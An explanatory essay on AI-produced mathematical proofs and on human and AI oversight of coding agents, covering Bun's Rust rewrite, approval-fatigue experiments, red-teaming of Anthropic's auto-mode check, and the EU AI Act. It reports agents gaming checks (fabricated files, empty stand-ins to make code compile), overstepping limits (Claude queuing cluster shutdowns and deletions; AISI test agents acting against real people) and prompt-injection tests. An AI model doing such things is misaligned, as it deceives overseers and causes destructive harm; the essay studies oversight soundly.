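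In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company, finished a formal version of the original proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published articles were small, such as misprints, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial was in the argument for a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different argument that avoids the flaw in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

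That mistake had survived for almost 40 years among the people who understood the subject best. It probably lasted because each specialist relied on the others' published theorems without proving them again, as any large project requires. The specialists were still right about the result. Their understanding was a good guide to what was true, but it could not guarantee that every step in 15,000 pages was correct.

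The formal proof moves some of the difficulty into the definitions. To know what Axiom proved, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who said they had carefully checked them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the kernel accepted the proof. This is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a real sporadic group, because the theorem would then be false and the kernel would reject any proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it covers groups it shouldn't, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

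It could help to compare Axiom's definitions with Höhn's separate constructions of 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026). *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Bad formalisation could, for example, fill libraries with definitions that nobody has read but every later proof depends on.

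### Correct, but not yet understood

Alpöge was involved in three major results that came out on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks them by how well "digested" they are. The result on the Euler equations for fluids comes first and has a proof that people can read. The Navier–Stokes result comes second, with a paper whose strategy is broadly clear but that still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. All three came with formal proofs, so the ranking measures how well people can understand the results, which Lean's proof-checking kernel does not test.

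Two months earlier, in a declaration published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution nearly always contained new ideas. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will disrupt this process, because mathematicians must be willing to develop AI's ideas.

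The Riemann hypothesis fits their argument well. Williams notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true and had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it. The certificate therefore confirmed what most of them already believed. They had also hoped that a proof would bring new ideas, but Williams says this one is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it does.

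Other mathematicians welcome the results and expect understanding to follow where it is worth having. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians have always used theorems they had not fully digested, so a verified machine proof gives them more to build on. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which made finding one's longitude easy and which nobody regrets. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but the classification of finite simple groups supports his point about undigested theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes a more everyday benefit. He still does the proving himself, and uses AI and Lean to check and improve his papers.

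The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will still work to understand proofs. So far, people have been quick to do so for the Riemann hypothesis. Within five days the proof was less than 1/200 of its original length. Rubinstein has a 265-page draft that explains the argument for the zeta function in classical terms, though he wrote it with three AI systems and it still assumes 13 hypotheses without proving them. But this is the most famous proof of the century and would attract readers in any case. The medallists' worry is more serious for the hundreds of lesser results that OpenAI released in one day. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the second reply to the declaration, agrees that understanding is the goal but blames universities and journals for rewarding the number of papers long before AI could write them. If he is right, a young mathematician who spends two years explaining a machine's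 proof may get little credit for it.

Credit is already in dispute. The medallists say that rushed announcements often leave no time to cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. OpenAI named only itself as the author of its 722 papers, and Friedman calls company authorship highly unusual for a mathematical article. Mathematicians had already issued another statement on AI in 2026, the Leiden Declaration. 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, reports that Park Han-woo, a dean of social sciences at Yeungnam University, interprets the declaration as a warning that AI's answers must not replace human judgment and responsibility. Readers no longer need an author's reputation to trust that a formally checked step is correct. But somebody still has to cite earlier work, explain the ideas and answer questions, and Tao is glad that the Riemann proof at least has a human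 author who can help.

Nobody has measured whether mathematicians are losing skill, so the concern rests on judgement and on trials with other learners. 정 also quotes Kwon Hyunwoo, a doctoral student at Brown University, who worries that students with access to a language model will skip the frustrating exercises that teach them to find their own ideas. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Unlike Go players, who must still play every tournament game unaided, research mathematicians are free to prove theorems with help.

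The skill most worth protecting is probably judging whether a formal definition describes the right object, because the kernel cannot do this. Mathematicians could become much worse at spotting a false step in a long proof without letting more false theorems through. But if fewer of them understood the zeta function or the sporadic groups, fewer could judge whether those objects had been defined correctly. Some statements already need a lot of this work. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib contains.

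### Fields without a kernel

Lean can settle a dispute about a proof because the claim and everything it depends on can be written down exactly. This is partly possible in programming, where a person can prove that code meets a formal specification, but most AI-written software that people review doesn't have one.

Most expert judgments depend on facts outside the text. Lean could confirm that the depreciation in a company's accounts adds up, but not that the machine being depreciated exists. A formal version of Galen's anatomy could have been consistent and still wrongly given the human lower jaw two bones. A diagnosis depends on what is wrong with the patient, and a legal ruling depends on how to interpret a text that reasonable people read differently. Even in physics, the kernel checks only the mathematics. Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster have proved that a fluid obeying the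 Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water never does, so the equations must stop describing it at some point, and finding that point takes experiments.

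## Human oversight of AI agents

Mathematicians can leave a formal proof to Lean's kernel, but most of the work that companies give to AI agents has no such checker, so a person has to supervise it. Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The supervisor has four jobs:

1. Set the task, including what the agent must leave alone.
2. Approve or refuse risky actions, such as deleting the old records.
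3. Read the output and decide whether it is good enough to use.
4. Investigate failures, for instance when a customer's last order has vanished.

Investigating can take the most skill, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents hid failures by making up files or quietly replacing a source they could not reach. The supervisor then has to work out what happened from the raw log of the agent's actions. Usually the supervisor also wants the work finished, and so has a reason to approve it.

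### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that up to 64 copies of Claude did this in 11 days, and that he was the only engineer supervising them.

The original had 535,496 lines, so the agents translated almost 49,000 lines a day. An engineer who can review 400 lines an hour would need about 120 hours to read that many. The actual review load was heavier, because the finished change added just over a million lines. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take the same engineer more than three hours to read.

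Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he could not have read all of it in 11 days. Most of the checking was automatic:

- Bun already had a test suite that makes over a million individual checks. It is written in a third language, so it worked on the new version too.
- The Rust compiler refuses to build code that contains certain kinds of mistake. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors.
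- Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.

Sumner mostly supervised the process. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that wouldn't compile and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours. Before he accepted the new version, he made sure the tests were really running.

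The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the story, but he describes several of the faults in detail. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the Zig version always carried out an instruction inside a check. The Rust version kept the check in the copy that developers used for debugging but dropped it, along with the instruction, from the copy that users received. The translating agents, the reviewing agents and the tests all missed the difference.

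One person can evidently supervise far more work than he can read if he has good tests that the agents did not write. But Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, before language models could help, and had translated part of it by hand from another language. That experience probably helped him notice when the agents were avoiding the task. As in Bainbridge's automated plants, someone who takes over Bun after years of only supervising agents will lack that experience, even though they will still have the tests.

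OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

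A supervisor who expects an agent to fail three times in four has good reason to check its work closely, and gets plenty of practice. When the agent succeeds 79% of the time, close checking finds fewer failures, but the supervisor still doesn't know which fifth of the work is bad. The amount of work is also growing. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A researcher who spent half of each day checking would have to review those 3.1 agent-workdays in half a day, a rate of more than six per full day.

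### Does supervising an agent wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", but only part of their argument rests on studies of people supervising agents.

| Step in the argument | Main support |
|---|---|
| Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so a person has to watch it while it runs | Reasoning about how agents work |
| The agent's plans, commands and messages come faster than a person can follow | Descriptions and studies of agents |
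| Supervisors take shortcuts | Studies of developers who use coding agents |
| People who watch instead of acting lose track of what is going on | Older automation, including a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris |
| Over time they lose the skill to judge the work | Older automation, colonoscopy and chatbots |
| Agents trained on tired people's approval learn to make approval easy | A prediction, with some support from studies of flattering chatbots |

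Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee agents. They treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Relying on tests can be sensible, as Sumner's case shows, but his tests existed before the agents wrote their code. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

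The step about losing skill over time matters most because lost skill, unlike fatigue, can't be recovered overnight. It also lacks direct evidence from people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows these supervisors for months and tests what they can still do alone. They rely on Bainbridge, the Polish colonoscopy study and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The recordings show brain activity during a task, not what the person can do a year later. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also states that the evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking is early.

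Older automation is a reasonable guide to AI agents but not a close match. A pilot on a quiet flight may have nothing to decide for hours, whereas someone supervising a coding agent keeps describing what they want, reading plans and rejecting some of them. This should keep some skills in use. Debugging skills are more at risk, because agents now do much of the debugging, and the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less about it when they had access to AI. Software companies also have no equivalent of the compulsory simulator checks that would reveal a pilot's decline.

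Training on human approval could create a different danger, even with a fresh and skilled supervisor. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If people approve quickly whenever a summary sounds confident, training will produce more confident summaries, whether or not the work is better, and mistakes will become harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and nobody has yet shown it happening with agents. A developer could weaken it by checking a sample of approved work and training on whether it was correct.

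Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This difference shows only that adapting to agents is harder.

### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

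Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on what the agent should do next. Many of those rejections may express a preference rather than catch a mistake.

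Anthropic got better evidence by planting errors. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Once in each session, a request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. An AI check called auto mode judged the same commands. The testers caught 13.6% of them and the AI check caught 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

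| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the AI check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the AI blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, not six. Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and the AI.

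Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The company also gives no false-alarm rate for the AI check in this test, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, these objections probably can't explain a gap between 14% and 89%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue or habit, because the drop happened too quickly to be a loss of professional skill. It supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim about attention but doesn't test their claim about skill. Some of the decline may also come from a change in the mix of testers, because those who approve everything reach their fiftieth request sooner.

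Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off, so the AI check was often used where there had been no check before.

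People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the same study found experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when to step in, but the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more mistakes, because someone who no longer approves each step can only step in by interrupting.

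Scientists seem to choose what to check as well. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that they asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. This figure undercounts their checking, because they could also test an answer in the laboratory or look it up.

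### The case for less human checking

Supervisors may be exchanging the skill of finding small errors in code, such as a misplaced bracket, for the more useful skill of correcting agents' instructions. When Sumner's agents made a mistake, he usually changed their instructions instead of the code, which stopped the same mistake in hundreds of other files.

Losing a skill can also be harmless. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who use calculators and get slower at mental arithmetic. The skill is narrow, the tool is very reliable, and mistakes usually do little harm. The same is true of much of what programmers used to memorise. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about language models because people can hand over reasoning, writing and judgment all at once, and people need those abilities to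 evaluate anything, including the model.

People can also make a good system worse by overruling it. The physicians in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, for example, would have scored higher if they had submitted the model's own answers. As an agent improves, it takes fewer wrong objections to cancel out the benefit of a supervisor's corrections. This argument is weaker where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. For example, wrongly allowing a destructive command may destroy a whole database, which is far worse than the few minutes lost by refusing a harmless one.

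The most serious challenge to human oversight is that another AI can check an agent's actions. It can read everything, it doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Anthropic also reports an internal case where Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. The AI check flagged the commands before they ran, but a person reviewing their fiftieth request of the day could easily have approved them.

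### Who checks the checker?

An AI checker may share the errors of the agent it checks. Sumner hid the authoring agent's reasoning from his reviewing agents so that it could not persuade them, which removed one cause of shared error. But all the agents were copies of one model, so they could still misread a familiar-looking line in the same way. A checker built on another company's model might help, though the attack on KataGo also worked in some games against Go programs that other teams had trained. Ibrahim and colleagues add that if many organisations buy the same system, one flaw could affect all of them.

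Someone also has to measure how often the checker is wrong. Anthropic could report that its AI check caught 89% of the planted commands only because the right answer for each was known in advance. A second AI could write such a test, but then someone would have to validate the second AI. The need for a qualified judge doesn't prove that one exists, which was the weakness in Ibn ʿAqil's argument about mujtahids.

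This chain of checkers can end in something that doesn't depend on an AI's opinion. In mathematics, that can be a proof assistant's kernel. For the shop's new database, somebody can pick 200 customers and check that all their orders are there. This takes much less skill than moving the database, but the person must know that orders can go missing and where to look. The Finnish accountants had nobody with that kind of knowledge when they lost their software, so nobody noticed the missing step until clients asked.

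Outside testers can help improve AI checks. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its AI check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and Apollo tried again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so 7% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, but the exercise shows that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied.

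Another company tested whether text hidden in web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode on, but the testers had designed the attacks against an older model. KataGo's repaired version also stopped the original attack, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat it. A test that lets attackers adapt to the current defence would be more convincing.

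Such tests may also get harder to run. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, think that machines can't take over oversight completely, however well they perform. In their main example, a military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target and still miss a reason not to shoot. They argue that people notice such reasons through trained judgment that nobody can write down as rules, and that if anyone could, engineers would already have built it into the machine. The weak point is the inference that if nobody can write the judgment down, no machine can exercise it. Nobody wrote down how to judge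 a Go position, yet programs learned to do it better than people. Their point about responsibility is harder to answer, because an AI can't stand trial for a killing or be ashamed of it.

None of this justifies having a person approve every command, since that person added almost nothing in Anthropic's test. Their attention would probably be more useful in choosing the task, questioning the plan, building tests and investigating failures. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But people who review nothing else will face the hardest decisions with the least practice, like the operator Bainbridge described.

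### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

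The Act, passed in 2024, scheduled these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems like the one that screens applicants. The duties depend on a system's purpose, so they often won't cover an agent that writes ordinary software.

Article 14 sensibly makes the provider responsible for designing a system that a person can oversee, instead of leaving everything to the user. But awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it, since even trained experts show this bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. Neither article requires overseers to take regular tests like those pilots take. A company could therefore appoint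 a trained person with full authority who, like Anthropic's testers, catches about one dangerous command in seven.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate verification rules out copying, but both people may still make the same mistake if they start from the system's suggestion.

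### Ways to protect the supervisor's judgment

Supervisors could record their own view before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because of a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. People may dislike systems that do this, and the study concerned advice on decisions, not long tasks by agents. Nobody could have written their own version of Sumner's million lines first, but a supervisor could spend ten minutes noting how she would do a task and what might go wrong before opening the agent's plan. This would also give her practice and leave a record of how often she was right.

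The exam trial by Fischer, Rau and Rilke showed that forcing people to work alone first doesn't always help. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn more generally that a remedy for one problem can worsen another, as when detailed explanations overload people until they accept whatever the AI suggests. A company that adds a question to every approval may just give people more to click through, so it should probably save such questions for a few important decisions.

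**Planting errors** has the best evidence of any method for measuring how well people check work. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags, and Anthropic's experiment shows that the method also works with agents. One planted error per person is enough to assess a large group, but assessing an individual takes many more.

Testing supervisors with planted errors can reveal a weakness but doesn't correct it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining, but they cite no trial of this with people who supervise agents. They also warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to pass the test without getting better at the job. The tests can also only include errors that somebody has thought of. Before 2022, for example, nobody would have thought to test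 Go professionals on KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones.

A company could also track how long reviews take. If reviewers approve as much as before in half the time, they may have stopped reading carefully, or they may have become quicker at it. The company could find out which by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

The evidence on scheduled work without AI comes from other professions and is mixed. Frequent landings seem to have kept pilots accurate. Regular days without AI did not prevent the fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate, but the rate did not fall at the Japanese hospital. No one has run such a trial with supervisors of agents. If a company tried it, finding real faults in the agents' work would probably be better practice than writing routine code by hand, because supervisors will need to find faults when something goes wrong.

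Few companies will pay for much of this while their agents are working well, as Gan and Gan's model predicts.

Public funding for independent evaluators could keep some experts in practice whether or not a company finds it profitable. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. It has expertise, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Apollo's work on the AI check is good evidence that outsiders find errors, but Anthropic was the client for that work and decided what to publish. A publicly funded evaluator has less reason to please the company, though it still needs access to the company's models.

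Evaluators also make mistakes. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. The institute published what had gone wrong so that other evaluators can avoid the same mistake.
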